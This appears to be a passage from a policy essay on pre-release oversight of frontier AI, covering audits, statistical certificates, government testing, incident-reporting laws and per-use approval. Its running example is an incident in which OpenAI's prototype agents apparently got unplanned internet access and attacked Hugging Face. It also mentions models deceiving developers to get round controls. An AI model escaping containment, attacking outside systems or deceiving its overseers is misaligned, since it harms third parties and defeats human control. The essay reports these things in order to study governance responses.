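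A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this prototype. It might even have made such incidents more common, because developers would run more tests like this one to produce the evidence about dangerous abilities that an authority demands. The FDA already reviews the plan for a drug's first human trial, because the trial itself can hurt people. The equivalent for AI would be to review a developer's plan for containing a model before the developer trains it or runs a dangerous test, as *Certified Safe* recommends.

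Reviewing the plan might not have been enough, because OpenAI already had rules to keep the agents apart and offline, and an official who read them in April might well have approved them. A stopping rule that automatically halted the work after any unplanned internet access, until someone outside the team had investigated, would have helped more. The first pause would then have come in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Large drug trials have independent monitoring boards that can recommend such a pause, but OpenAI left the decision in June to the staff on call.

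### What could work without full approval

Several narrower checks could do part of the job. The table shows who could carry out each one and what power they would have.

| Check | Who could do it | Access needed | What could force a delay | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Private auditors | Confidential records, staff and models | A law, customer or insurer that insists on an audit | Limited reviews, mostly on the developer's terms |
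| Statistical certificate | A testing laboratory, using a limit set by an authority | The ability to run the model and see its confidence scores | A law that makes the certificate a condition of release | Research only |
| Government testing | National institutes and security agencies | The model and its safeguards before release | A separate legal power, such as export control | In use, mostly voluntary |
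| Published frameworks and incident reports | Developers, with a state or EU authority checking | Documents and prompt reports | Mainly penalties afterwards; the EU can also restrict a model | Required in California and the EU |
| Approval of each use | Existing regulators, such as the FDA | The finished product and its test results | The regulator refuses permission | Required for some uses, such as many medical devices |

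#### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety and security claims against confidential evidence. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. Such an audit would not depend on a release, so it could have covered OpenAI's July tests.

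The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers adopt this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

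An audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as management, automatic monitoring of the models, and a new review after a serious incident.

Companies would normally pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, as with Europe's notified bodies. To counter this, the proposal calls for a body to oversee auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But their case for examining confidential evidence is sound, since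 an outsider with access only to the public product could not have seen what happened at OpenAI.

The July investigation gives an idea of how much access auditors can currently get. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and took no payment. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, which a regulator would most need to know.

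The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said such investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At present a developer can refuse any of this, and an auditor who finds a serious problem can't stop a release. A law could change both, and so could a large customer, such as a government, by refusing to buy from unaudited developers.

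#### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl propose that an authority first publicly set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs over which that limit applies. A laboratory then tests whether the model stays within the limit. Separating the steps stops a developer from choosing its own pass mark after seeing the results. Any material update requires a new test against the same limit.

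Their method takes an input that the model handles correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the laboratory records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the laboratory can calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. It repeats this for many pictures and averages the results. On small neural networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could work out the exact error rate, the estimates were within 1% of it.

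Averages from a sample have a margin of error, which Levy and Perl limit with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For 99% confidence that the true average is no more than t above the measured one, the laboratory needs about n starting pictures:

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

If the acceptable failure rate is one in 1,000, t can be no larger than one in 1,000, and n is about 2.3 million pictures. For the aviation limit of one in a billion, which Levy and Perl use in their example of an automatic braking system, n is about 2.3 billion billion. No laboratory could test that many pictures. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl did not certify a real system.

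General-purpose models raise other difficulties. When researchers added random typos to text, the confidence scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied, although the estimates were still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points in an exact check. The method also assumes errors occur by chance, so it doesn't measure how a model would respond to an attacker. The authority must also define the range of inputs in advance, which it can do for pictures of pedestrians but not for everything people might ask a chatbot. A certificate of this kind could cover one use of a model, but not the whole model.

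#### Government testers

Government institutes can see classified information about weapons and attacks that private auditors can't. But Britain's AI Security Institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, and so do American officials under the executive order of June 2026. The order gives them no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

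Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also stop a model through export controls. Mills reports that it used them against Anthropic by requiring licences for Fable and Mythos. Export control is a poor substitute for a safety review because it is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a developer can't prepare for it by meeting a published standard.

Conner notes that the government has not published its testing framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and whether American developers may still share models with other governments. If developers can't, each country's institute would have to rely on tests it can't repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept the results of AI on institutional faith. That applies to government testers as well as developers,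 so an institute should publish at least its methods and a summary of its findings.

#### Duties to publish and report

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. This duty applies even before a model is released. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

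How useful these reports are depends on how an incident is defined. As signed, California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in July. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The first warnings in May almost certainly don't, although a report then would have been the most useful.

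European law applies stricter duties to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training ends. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models itself, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can act early if it learns of a danger, but developers don't need its permission to release a model.

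#### Approving each use

Regulators could approve the products built on a general-purpose model instead of the model itself. The FDA can do this for an app that adjusts insulin doses, because it knows who will use the app and what a wrong dose would do. It can examine the finished app, refuse to approve it, and require a new review if the model changes. This avoids most of the difficulty of assessing a model with open-ended uses, and in some fields regulators already have the necessary powers and expertise.

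Approving each use of AI works only where someone applies for approval. The makers of general chatbots don't have to apply, and a criminal who uses the same model to plan an attack won't. OpenAI's prototype had no customers and no intended product, so a regulator that approves uses wouldn't have examined it either.
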